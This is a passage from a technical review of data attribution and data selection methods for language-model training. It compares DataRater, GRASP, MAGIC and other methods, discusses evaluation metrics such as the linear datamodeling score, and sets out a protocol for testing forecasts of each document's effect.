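The scorers in PDS and MATES learn from values computed beforehand. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) instead trains its scorer directly on the effect its ratings have on a language model. The scorer, which has 50 million parameters, rates every sequence in a batch, and a softmax converts the ratings into positive weights that add up to 1. The language model takes two training steps using these weights. *DataRater* then measures the model's loss on held-out text, differentiates it back through both steps to the scorer's parameters, and adjusts them to lower that loss.

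This is a metagradient with one more application of the chain rule. Metagradient descent learns a separate number for each example in its pool, whereas DataRater learns a function that can score any text. To stabilize training, Calian and colleagues averaged over eight language models with 400 million weights each and periodically restarted them, so that the scorer learned from models at different stages of training.

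They then filtered three datasets and trained new models with 50 million to 1 billion weights. Results improved in 73 of 84 comparisons across datasets, model sizes and measures. The best share of data to discard was 75 per cent for the Pile, 50 per cent for a lightly filtered version of C4, and 10 per cent for the standard C4, where the gains were small. For each dataset, the best share was the same at every model size, so a developer can find it with a small model.

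The largest saving for a 1-billion-weight model was 46.6 per cent of its training compute, after subtracting the compute used to run the scorer. Training the scorer took another 58.4 per cent of the compute for such a run, which is more than it would save on a single model of that size.

Many of the lowest-scoring sequences were plainly broken or odd, including wrongly encoded text, scanning errors, long stretches of blank space, tables of numbers and private security keys. Text in languages other than English also scored low. The held-out data came from the Pile, which is over 97 per cent English, so those scores are weak evidence of how useful that text would be to a developer who wants a multilingual model. *SkillRater* (2026) addresses a related problem in data that combines images and text by training a separate scorer for each ability, because a single scorer has to trade one ability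 off against another.

Researchers disagree about how many training steps ahead such a scorer should look. Calian and colleagues tried up to eight steps for DataRater and found that two worked about as well. In PDS, cutting the horizon from 100 steps to one lowered accuracy only from 45.0 to 44.6. But Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, report that looking only a few steps ahead does significant harm. They differentiate through a whole run or through long segments, each usually a tenth or a twentieth of the run. Eight steps is a very short horizon for pre-training, so the DataRater comparison doesn't show whether looking thousands of steps ahead would help.

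Driss and colleagues can also replace the separate weight for each example with a simple rule based on fixed features of the text, so that they can weight new examples too. They worked on reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. On science, mathematics and coding questions, learned weights lowered the test loss to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selection method based on attribution scores. They report that the weights also transfer to much larger models, but none of these experiments involved pre-training.

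Du, Li and Yang (2026) explain in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* why training a scorer through its effect on a weighted objective can fail. In the objective they analyse, an example gains weight only if its estimated value is above the current weighted average. As the best examples gain weight, the average rises and more examples fall below it, until nearly all the weight is on one example, much as in the literal solution to the PDS conditions. The scorer separates good data from bad early in training but later loses this ability. It also tends to rely on features that are easy to learn, even if they don't carry over to other data.

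To fix this, they compute a value for each example and fit the scorer to it with a squared error, essentially as PDS does. The value is the difference between two models' losses on the example, where one of the models was also trained on the validation data. In fine-tuning, the scorer transferred to new datasets and larger models. Du and colleagues add that earlier methods of this type had not been shown to generalise to unseen data, and that DataRater needed a separate scorer for each dataset. A scorer fitted to one web crawl might therefore need retraining for a very different source.

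In pre-training, *BLISS* (2025) also trains a scorer and a proxy together, without using any external pretrained models. It reports improvements for Pythia and LLaMA models, but with higher peak memory use.

### Judging the text alone

Most corpus filtering is simpler. Rules remove documents that are too short or full of symbols. A quality classifier learns to tell trusted text, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that resemble the trusted text. DSIR selects documents whose short word sequences occur about as often as they do in a trusted source. Perplexity-based selection uses an existing language model to measure how predictable each document is. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that uses word-frequency statistics instead of a language model and filters over 1,000 times faster.

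A newer approach trains a scorer on a large language model's judgements of a sample of documents. QuRating did this with GPT-3.5, and *Edu-QuRating* (2026) applies the idea to educational quality. It scored 322 million web documents and kept the 16 per cent that passed thresholds for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. The approach resembles PDS, except that the labels describe how good a document looks and are not based on any training run.

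*MATES* compares several of these approaches on the same corpus. All the models had a billion weights and trained on 25 billion tokens. SemDeDup removes documents that mean nearly the same thing as others.

| Method | Basis for selection | Average accuracy (%) | Training and selection (10¹⁹ operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | None | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| DSIR | Similarity to Wikipedia | 46.3 | 17.7 |
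| DsDm | Effects estimated with a fixed proxy | 46.7 | 22.0 |
| QuRating | GPT-3.5's judgements of quality | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| SemDeDup | Removal of near-duplicates | 47.1 | 19.1 |
| MATES | Effects measured during the run | 47.5 | 20.0 |

The standard error on each average is nearly half a point, so the order of the middle rows means little. But removing near-duplicates did at least as well here as estimating each document's effect in advance, and it used less computation. Methods such as PDS and DsDm score documents independently, so they miss the redundancy that SemDeDup removes. Combining the two approaches seems an obvious thing to try.

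Engstrom and colleagues found that a quality classifier and DSIR did no better than random selection, even when they gave both methods the same target tasks as DsDm. They suggest that such filters make the data cleaner but less varied. How good a text looked to a person also poorly predicted whether DsDm would select it. Its top choices for SQuAD included a rambling advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary page that became repetitive.

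A sensible-looking criterion can improve a measurement other than the one that matters. According to the survey, among QuRating's criteria, selecting by writing style gave the lowest perplexity but little improvement on downstream tasks.

### Good selections from poor scores

Engstrom and colleagues trained on millions of selected sequences together, so they did not test whether the sofa advertisement helps a model answer questions. The selection could have worked just as well if the advertisement's score were wrong.

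As with proxy models, random errors in the scores average out. But a selection can also be good when the scorer has only learned to recognise helpful topics or styles. Suppose half a corpus is question-and-answer pages, which lower the loss by 1 unit on average, and half is sales pages, which raise it by 1. Within each half, the effects have a standard deviation of 1.6. A scorer that recognises only the type of page would have a correlation of 0.53 with the true effects, about as high as the PDS scorer's correlation with its computed scores. Keeping only the question-and-answer pages would produce a clearly better model. But the scorer could not tell which of two such pages was better, and about 27 per cent of the pages it kept would raise the loss.

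The published results for PDS don't distinguish between these possibilities, because the 0.52 correlation covers all the held-out documents together. A better check would be the correlation among documents that match in topic, style and length.

When Gu and colleagues computed scores with a proxy of only 8.7 million weights, the selected data gave an accuracy of 44.0, close to the 43.8 from DSIR, which only counts word sequences. They infer that scores from very small models depend mainly on patterns that are easy to learn. Larger proxies led to better selections, but the scorer predicted their scores less accurately. A scorer can therefore fit its labels well because the labels are simple, so a high correlation alone is not a reason to trust it.

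DataRater's scores vary within individual sources, so its scorer has learned to do more than identify a document's source. But much of that variation comes from a long tail of very low scores, and garbled text is easy to spot. Discarding garbled text could improve a model considerably even if the scores for ordinary documents were close to random.

*GRASP* (2026) scores a pool of web text before the target model exists, then trains a 1-billion-weight model on 25 billion tokens of the selected data. This model had the lowest held-out loss of the methods compared. The paper presents the result as evidence that the scores are useful at that scale, and says explicitly that it is not a direct test of their accuracy for the larger model.

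## Checking predictions against actual training runs

The most direct test of a score is to change the data, train again and compare the result with the prediction. Researchers do this in five main ways.

| Check | Training needed | What a good result establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out one example, with the same seed and data order | One control run, plus one run per example | The score is right for that example in that run |
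| Remove random subsets | One run for each subset and seed | The scores, added up, rank similar random removals correctly |
| Remove the top-ranked examples | For each seed, one run without them and one without a random set of the same size | The top group matters more than a random group |
| Branch from a checkpoint with altered batches | Part of a run for each branch | The altered documents matter at that stage of training |
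| Train on the selected corpus | One run for each method and seed, plus the scoring | The selection is useful |

### How to run the checks

Researchers can leave out one example on a fixed trajectory by training a control run and then repeating it with that example's loss weight set to zero. Deleting the example from the data file is riskier because it could change the position of every later example. The program should also keep dividing the loss by the original batch size, or the remaining examples in the batch will each count for slightly more. Apart from hardware noise, the difference between the two finished models is the trajectory-specific effect. Estimating the average effect takes far more runs, as the twin-run experiment with the two biographies showed.

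Removing the top-ranked examples takes fewer runs, but a failure is hard to interpret because the model may learn the same things from similar documents that remain. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic output from a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33 per cent but raised perplexity by 21 per cent. The document scores reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 when the researchers instead suppressed small clusters of high-scoring tokens, so the scores did contain useful information, but removing whole documents was a poor way to use it.

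Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe how to branch from a checkpoint. The researcher picks test questions on which the model shows some behaviour at a given checkpoint, then looks in the preceding batches for documents that may have caused it. The researcher then loads the weights and optimizer state from the previous checkpoint, edits those documents and repeats the training between the two checkpoints. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, each branch repeats a tenth of the run. Editing a few tokens isolates a cause well but may have too little effect to measure. Removing many documents has more effect, but it also changes word frequencies and the mix of topics.

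If the test questions are chosen because the original checkpoint answered them correctly, some of those answers will have been lucky, and almost any change to the training data will lower the score on those questions. Training a second branch with the same number of randomly chosen documents edited shows how much of the drop comes from this selection. A branch also measures the effect only at the point where its training stops, and the effect on the finished model may differ.

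### The linear datamodeling score

Random subsets are the standard test of attribution methods, and the LDS is the usual way to score it. Ilyas and Engstrom compute it as follows:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data that all leave out the same share, such as 1 per cent.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its output, such as its loss on one test example.
3. Use the attribution method to predict the output for each subset, usually by adding up the scores of individual examples.
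4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs.

If there are no ties, the rank correlation for B subsets is

LDS = 1 − 6Σd² / [B(B² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here is a case with four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted change in loss | Rank | Observed change in loss | Rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
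| 2 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.03 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Multiplying all four predictions by ten makes them about nine times too large on average, but their ranks don't change, so the LDS doesn't measure absolute size. It doesn't test the sign of a score either. Every subset leaves out the same number of examples, so adding a constant to every example's score shifts all the predictions equally. A method could score every document as helpful when half of them are harmful and still get a perfect LDS.

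Four subsets are also far too few. A useless method would get an LDS of at least 0.4 in nine of the 24 possible orderings. Even with 50 subsets, its LDS would have a standard deviation of 0.14. Researchers often average the LDS over many test examples, but this removes only some of the noise because the scores all come from the same retrained models.

The seed limits the score as well. Vary and colleagues' formula for the best possible correlation with single runs extends easily to averages. If v is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the subset, then averaging R runs per subset gives a limit of

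1 / √(1 + v/R)

For their image classifier, where v was 3.43, ten runs per subset would raise the limit from 0.48 to 0.86. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, where v was 0.39, the limit would rise from 0.85 to 0.98. A low LDS can therefore come from a noisy test instead of a poor method, and scores from papers that used different numbers of seeds are not comparable.

### Good subset predictions from bad scores

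If the effects of documents add up, then over random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true changes equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects across individual documents. However, the documents with the largest effects dominate this correlation.

For example, suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 100 raise or lower the loss by 10 units each and the other 9,900 by 0.1 each. A method predicts the effects of the 100 perfectly, but for the rest it gets only the size right and guesses the sign. If models were trained on random halves of the corpus, the correlation between the method's predictions and the true results would be about 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. Yet the method would get the sign wrong for about half of the 9,900 ordinary documents, which are the ones a developer has most trouble judging.

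The test is practical because it measures many documents at once. The combined effect of 500 random documents varies about 22 times as much as the effect of one, since the standard deviation of a sum of independent effects grows with the square root of their number. Seed noise therefore matters much less, but the result is evidence about the scores as a set rather than any individual score.

### MAGIC in favourable conditions

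Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data. The average LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared it with TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function with a simplified curvature matrix. The better of these two reached only about 0.25 on the image task, and neither did better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

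MAGIC also predicted the losses themselves closely, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plots.

The conditions were very favourable to MAGIC because the seed and data order stayed fixed and the reference run was complete. The results therefore show only that an exact derivative can predict the outcomes of slightly altered versions of a completed run. The fixed seed may explain some of the gap between the methods, since Ilyas and Engstrom describe earlier methods as predicting the average over seeds.

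MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the removed share rose towards 20 per cent, as expected from a linear approximation. It should therefore be at least as accurate for removing a single example as for removing the 500 images in these tests. But none of the experiments trained a language model from scratch. Ilyas and Engstrom started with a pre-trained Gemma and tuned only a small set of added weights, and a third experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 short pieces of Wikipedia.

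### Random subsets of a pre-training pool

In pre-training, the correlations are much lower. *GRASP* evaluates its method by retraining a language model with 50 million weights on subsets of a web pool containing 10 billion tokens. The method starts from a sum of individual scores and subtracts a penalty for overlap. In its basic form, the predicted value of a subset S is

Σ aᵢ − λ ‖Σ φᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is document i's own score, φᵢ is a short list of numbers that summarises how the document would change the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two documents each have a score of 1 and a summary of length 1, and that λ is 0.1. Either one alone is worth 0.9. If their summaries are identical, the pair is worth 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, so the second document adds only 0.7. If the summaries are at right angles, the pair is worth 1.8.

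These are the average correlations over five sets of test questions. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.051 |
| TRAK | 0.118 |
| TracIn | 0.174 |
| GRASP | 0.361 |

Each loss was an average over a set of questions, which is easier to predict than the loss on one question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GRASP's correlation was 0.42 for the whole set but averaged 0.22 for individual questions.

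Retraining on 30 of the SciQ subsets with three seeds gave GRASP a correlation of 0.414, with a standard deviation of 0.046, compared with 0.235 for the best competing method. The lead is therefore unlikely to come from one lucky seed. But all three seeds used the same 30 subsets, and a different 30 would typically change a correlation of this size by about 0.17.

Most of GRASP's advantage came from the overlap terms. Without them, its average correlation was 0.086. But a version that shuffled which pairs of documents counted as similar still scored 0.237, so some of the gain apparently doesn't depend on knowing which documents overlap.

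The share of the pool kept for training also mattered a great deal on SciQ:

| Share kept | Individual scores only | With overlap terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 95% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 99% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The last row is the closest to removing a single document, and there the pairwise overlap terms made no difference. If the penalty covers the removed documents and q is the share removed, its individual terms grow in proportion to q and its pairwise terms in proportion to q², so the pairwise terms almost vanish when q is 0.01. Redundancy still matters when someone removes one document, because similar documents may remain in the corpus. But the adjustment for this redundancy is a single number for each document, so a good individual score could already include it.

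An LDS of 0.21 is weak evidence for ranking documents, and the figure is itself uncertain. BM25's correlation was −0.69 when 95 per cent of the pool was kept and −0.08 when 99 per cent was kept, which suggests that results at these shares are noisy.

### Short branches against cheap selectors

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, consider leave-one-out tests to take too much compute to be practical for language models, and note that even the LDS requires hundreds of retrained models. Their benchmark instead uses short training runs that start from saved checkpoints. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and saved checkpoints after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each selection method then picked 100,000 sequences from a pool of a million, and the model trained on them for 200 steps while the learning rate decayed. Most methods selected data expected to help on LAMBADA,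 and the benchmark scored them by the model's average accuracy on seven other benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy from step 10,000 (%) | Accuracy from step 30,000 (%) | Relative compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
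| Similarity of gradients | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |

The classifier, which only scores how educational a text is, beat gradient similarity from both checkpoints with about a tenth of the compute. Its lead from step 30,000 was 0.37 points. Jiao and colleagues report that repeating a branch with another seed changed the average by at most 0.1.

All the methods beat random selection, but the comparison slightly overstates their advantage. Each method added random noise to its ranking, as PDS did. The researchers tried four amounts of noise and reported the best result for each method, whereas random selection had nothing to tune. With a badly chosen amount of noise, some methods did worse than random selection.

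Selecting examples by their measured one-step effects on LAMBADA, which MATES only predicts, gave 50.36 from step 30,000, still below the classifier. Better predictions of these effects would therefore probably not have closed the gap. The problem seems to be that a one-step gain on LAMBADA is an imperfect guide to performance on seven other tests.

Scoring took ten times as much compute as training because the pool held ten candidates for every sequence used, and computing a gradient for a sequence takes about as much compute as training on it. A longer run that kept the same share of candidates would have the same ratio.

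### Whether influential examples contain what the model learned

Retraining can show that a group of documents matters without showing why. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested whether the training examples ranked highest by influence functions have the property the model learned. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus handled a test sentence correctly, the removed sentences had presumably taught it that pattern or fact. The researchers then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed group.

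The removal itself worked well for some patterns but badly for facts. The largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, fell from 86 to 54 per cent. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5 per cent, on facts whose supporting sentences had been removed from Wikipedia.

With the best influence method for each pattern, the share of the top ten that contained the target property was:

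| Property | Share of the top ten |
| --- | --- |
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | up to 86% |
| Limits on word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

These figures come from comparing each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. This comparison requires knowing which test sentence is correct. For reflexives and words that need a negative, measuring influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. BM25 found training sentences with reflexives perfectly, but the best influence method matched or beat it in all other cases.

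A sentence without the property may still have helped the model. "The boy hurt his knee" could help it learn to prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". For the model trained on Wikipedia, about 66 per cent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects. Some of these may have taught the model which answers are common. The study can't separate useful indirect evidence from errors, because that would require removing those sentences and retraining the model. It also used one seed and scored only a sample of 5 million sentences from each base corpus.

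Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, suggest why a gradient method may miss the document that taught a fact. If a model gives a token a probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the other one. A finished model is often confident about text it has learned from, so the tokens that state the fact may contribute almost nothing to the document's score.

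They tested the alternative loss on an existing fact-tracing benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. At the largest removal, switching to this loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC, though the EK-FAC figure also reflects a change in how it combines token scores. This is a large improvement for explaining a finished model, but it may matter less for forecasting, because a proxy that has never seen a candidate document is less likely to be confident about its text.

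Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts. When the number of documents that stated each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. This is a failure at finding sources, but a score near zero could still be an accurate estimate of a document's effect, because removing one of fifty documents that state the same fact should change very little. This kind of benchmark therefore may not measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing a document.

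Nadkarni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about facts by retraining from checkpoints. Their experiments supported the known link between how often two terms appear together and whether a model learns the fact that connects them. But existing methods for finding relevant documents did not fully explain the model's correct answers.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Matlin and colleagues (November 2026) distinguish five claims that researchers often confuse. Their paper reports no experiments, but the distinctions are useful for interpreting those in other papers.

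| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These documents contributed | An attribution estimate for a stated outcome and a stated change to the data | That they will be useful in a later run |
| This property explains the contribution | Inspection of the documents, including rival explanations | That the model really depends on the property |
| The relationship predicts new outcomes | Predictions tested on evidence not used to make them | That forecasting attribution scores also forecasts the effects of changing the data |
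| This change to the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | That the explanation was right, or that the change will help elsewhere |
| This is how the data shapes the model's computation | A separately tested account of the link between data, internal representations and behaviour | That it identifies the best data for a future run |

The third claim is the one a forecaster needs, and weaker evidence is easily mistaken for support for it. The PDS scorer's correlation was measured only against computed scores, and MAGIC's correlations were measured against altered versions of the reference run. The *DATE-LM* branches support the fourth claim for whole selections of data.

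The claims don't have to be established in order. A developer can find that a change helps without knowing why. But Matlin and colleagues think the explanation is the main thing attribution offers. A ranking of documents is useful for the run it was made for, whereas a property such as a particular structure or style could guide the choice of new data without further attribution. They propose testing whether such a property beats selectors that need less compute on a corpus that wasn't used to find it.

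The comparison must also give every method the same total compute, counting all the gradients, trial runs and other analysis that the attribution method needs. If discovery uses C_disc and a rival's own selection uses C_sel, the rival can use the difference, C_disc − C_sel, for more training or for trying different mixtures. On the *DATE-LM* figures, random selection could train for about 2,200 steps instead of 200 with the total compute that gradient similarity uses. *DATE-LM* lists compute beside accuracy but doesn't equalise it, so its results probably make the compute-heavy methods look better than this comparison would.

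Matlin and colleagues sketch an example in which researchers look for a useful property in 10 billion tokens, then use it to select data from a separate pool of 20 billion. They train a model with a billion weights on 10 billion selected tokens, using at least three seeds per method. The property passes if selecting by it significantly beats the best rival on new tasks, lowers accuracy on other tasks by no more than half a point and raises perplexity by no more than 1 per cent.

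Three seeds may not be enough, given how much benchmark scores varied between seeds in Magnusson and colleagues' models of this size. The significance test resamples the test questions, so it measures uncertainty about the questions but not about the training run. *DATE-LM* found that runs branched from a shared checkpoint vary much less, but they test only the last part of training.

### A protocol for a real forecast

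None of these evaluations recorded predictions for individual documents and then carried out a pre-training run to test them. Such a test could work as follows.

1. Write down the full plan for the target run, including the architecture, optimizer, schedule, rule for ordering the data and measured outcome. State whether a document will be added, replace another one or receive more weight.
2. Hold out some documents and seeds, and use only the others to develop the method. Keep near-copies together, so that no held-out document has a twin in the development set, and hold out some entire sources as well.
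3. Predict each held-out document's effect from reference runs alone. Give an amount in nats and a margin of error, then register the predictions with someone else before training starts.
4. Register the predictions of simple baselines at the same time. One should predict no effect for every document, and others could use length, word overlap with the test text or a quality classifier.
5. Train on the held-out documents with the held-out seeds, and compare every set of predictions with the results.

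Checking each document's effect on general performance separately would take far too many runs. A more practical design pairs documents that match in source, topic and length but differ in predicted benefit. For each seed, one run includes the document with the larger predicted benefit from every pair, and a second run includes the other. If 10,000 pairs have an average predicted difference of 0.0000005 nats and the effects are additive, the two runs should differ by 0.005 nats, which is more than four times the standard deviation between seeds in the twin-run experiment. A few seeds might therefore be enough, although changing so many documents may also make the runs vary more.

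Because the documents in each pair are matched on topic and source, a method that only recognises good topics or sources would gain nothing. The result would still be an average over pairs. To test individual forecasts, researchers can measure how training on a document changes the model's predictions of that document's text, tossing a coin to decide which document in each pair to include, as in the OLMo 2 experiment. Success on this test would not show that the method can forecast general performance.

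The comparison should include the size of the effects as well as their order. In the four-subset example, the best-fit line through zero for the observed changes against the predicted ones has a slope of 1.05, so the predictions are about the right size. Their squared errors add up to 0.0007, compared with 0.0050 for predicting no change. Multiplying the predictions by ten lowers the slope to 0.105 and raises the total squared error to 0.313, far worse than predicting no change, but leaves the LDS at 0.4.

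The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success, and give the baselines the same total compute. If the forecast fails, they can repeat a small reference run without a few influential examples. Wrong predictions for that run would suggest a problem with the estimator, while correct ones would suggest that the effects did not carry over to the target run.

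## Why predictions fail and how the failure shows

The pattern of errors in a failed forecast often shows whether the estimator misjudged the effects in its reference run or those effects did not carry over to the target run.

### The wrong optimizer

Deng and colleagues ran some of the few direct tests of scores for single examples in a language model. They used AdamW to continue training the published GPT-2 model on 512 blocks of text from WikiText-2, each 128 tokens long. For each of 50 blocks, they removed the block from one update, repeated the rest of the run with the same seed and data order, and measured the change in loss on other text. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the scores.

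| Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The SGD formula did poorly even at the lowest learning rate, where a linear approximation should be most accurate. This is a sign of an optimizer mismatch, because smaller steps do little to reduce the error it causes. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the mismatch caused a larger share of the error at low learning rates and for examples used near the end of training, presumably because other errors shrink there.

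Neither formula is better in general. When the researchers trained the digit network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.71 and the AdamW formula 0.05. A developer knows the planned optimizer before training, so they can avoid this error by using the matching formula and doing any extra computation it requires.

### Linear errors that build up

Once the formula matches the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error comes from treating the run as linear. Each step adds a small error, which grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over the run.

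The GPT-2 results show both effects. Going from 512 to 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens doubled the run from 48 steps to 96. The AdamW formula's correlation then fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001. For comparison, the small GPT-2 run in earlier sections had 9,536 steps and a peak learning rate of 0.0006.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B for 64 steps gave a correlation of 0.28 at a nominal learning rate of 0.000006 and 0.67 at 0.0000005. The actual learning rates were lower because training ended before the 100-step warm-up was complete.

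Low learning rates therefore make the scores much more accurate, but a model trained at such rates may learn too little to resemble the target. A less drastic check is to compare accuracy for examples used early and late in the reference run, since lower accuracy for the early ones suggests linearization error. In the digit networks, the AdamW formula ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, and its accuracy declined for earlier ones.

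Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. At step t, the error added to weight i is roughly proportional to

ηₜ [ ‖θ̇ₜ‖² / √v̂ₜ,ᵢ + (Hₜθ̇ₜ)ᵢ² / v̂ₜ,ᵢ ]

where θ̇ is the displacement that the method already tracks, H is the Hessian and v̂ is AdamW's corrected average of squared gradients. Both terms contain a square, so doubling the displacement quadruples the error but only doubles the predicted effect. Examples that move the weights furthest should therefore have the least reliable scores, relative to their size.

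In two networks trained on digits, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. It takes one more Hessian-vector product per step, so it can flag doubtful scores with little extra compute. It estimates the error in the weights, not in the held-out loss, and the researchers did not test it on a language model.

### How far to look ahead

Deng and colleagues tested the trade-off between short and long horizons by selecting data during training. At each step, their program drew a batch of candidates, estimated how much each would lower the validation loss K steps later, and trained the model on those with the largest estimated reductions.

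On the digit task, the horizons tested were 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the longest tested, the best horizon at the lowest learning rate may be longer.

Llama was then fine-tuned on half of the candidates in each batch. Choosing them by looking two steps ahead gave a test perplexity of 1.89, compared with 1.96 when the data was chosen in advance using scores from a completed run. TracIn scores from a completed run gave 2.15.

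That is discouraging for forecasts made before training, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting further ahead, because scores computed during training also come from the current model, the advantage *MATES* uses. The researchers add that scores from a completed run can do as well or better when training is short or the learning rate is low.

### Scores that overflow

*MathaMAGICal* trains language models from scratch, unlike the original tests of MAGIC. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic, in four families: worked examples, isolated sums, verbal procedures and short pieces of code. The models were trained on multiplying and then adding, and tested on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying.

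For a model with 86 million weights, 44.7 per cent of the scores from a full run of 30,518 steps were infinite or undefined. As the program worked backwards through the run, the vector that it carried grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step. A 32-bit number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Starting from a length of 1, growth of 0.4 per cent reaches that limit after

ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.004) ≈ 22,200 steps

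and growth of 0.5 per cent reaches it after about 17,800. Because the calculation starts at the end of training, the examples it fails to score are the earliest ones. At these rates, they would come from the first 27 to 42 per cent of the run, which is close to the share that failed.

The scores would fit in 64-bit floating-point numbers, but the predictions would still be absurd. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, which would mean that removing one block of 512 tokens changes the loss by that many nats.

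The researchers next limited the length of the vector during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and neither result was distinguishable from chance. Limiting the vector also shrinks the scores of earlier examples relative to later ones, so adding the scores together no longer makes much sense. The test used only 12 subsets per seed, so a true LDS of 0.5 would not be very surprising, but the results give no reason to trust the scores.

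Changing the optimizer didn't solve the problem either. A larger damping constant in AdamW, which should make the derivative smoother, stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

### Why short windows work

Much shorter calculations were accurate. The researchers took four checkpoints from a model with 152 million weights, trained each for another 100 steps on new blocks, and scored only those blocks. They then repeated each 100-step run 48 times, each time leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the blocks.

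| Test problems solved at the start of the window (out of 200) | Median LDS |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.86 |
| 89 | 0.99 |
| 174 | 0.99 |

This is the best evidence so far that a first-order method can work while a language model is acquiring a skill. But each prediction was of the loss at the end of its window, not the finished model's loss. The windows also used a constant learning rate and batches eight times as large as the main run's, so they were not excerpts from that run.

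Accuracy fell quickly as the window got longer. For the 86-million-weight model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. At the growth rate of the full run, the vector would grow only five- to sevenfold in 400 steps. The predictions therefore failed long before overflow became a risk, so a finite score is not evidence that a prediction is correct.

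Batch size may be part of the cause. Small batches gave worse results, but the experiments that used them usually also ran for more steps, and the researchers did not test the two effects separately.

Using no later steps was worse. The dot product of gradients at a window's first checkpoint had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same subsets. The dot product's rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic near the helpful end and web text near the harmful end, so a developer who judged the method by reading its top-ranked documents would probably have trusted it.

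### The same document in another run

Even the accurate scores in *MathaMAGICal* did not carry over to other runs. When windows used identical blocks but different batch sizes, optimizers or damping, the correlations between their block rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 means two runs rank a random pair of blocks in the same order about 53 per cent of the time.

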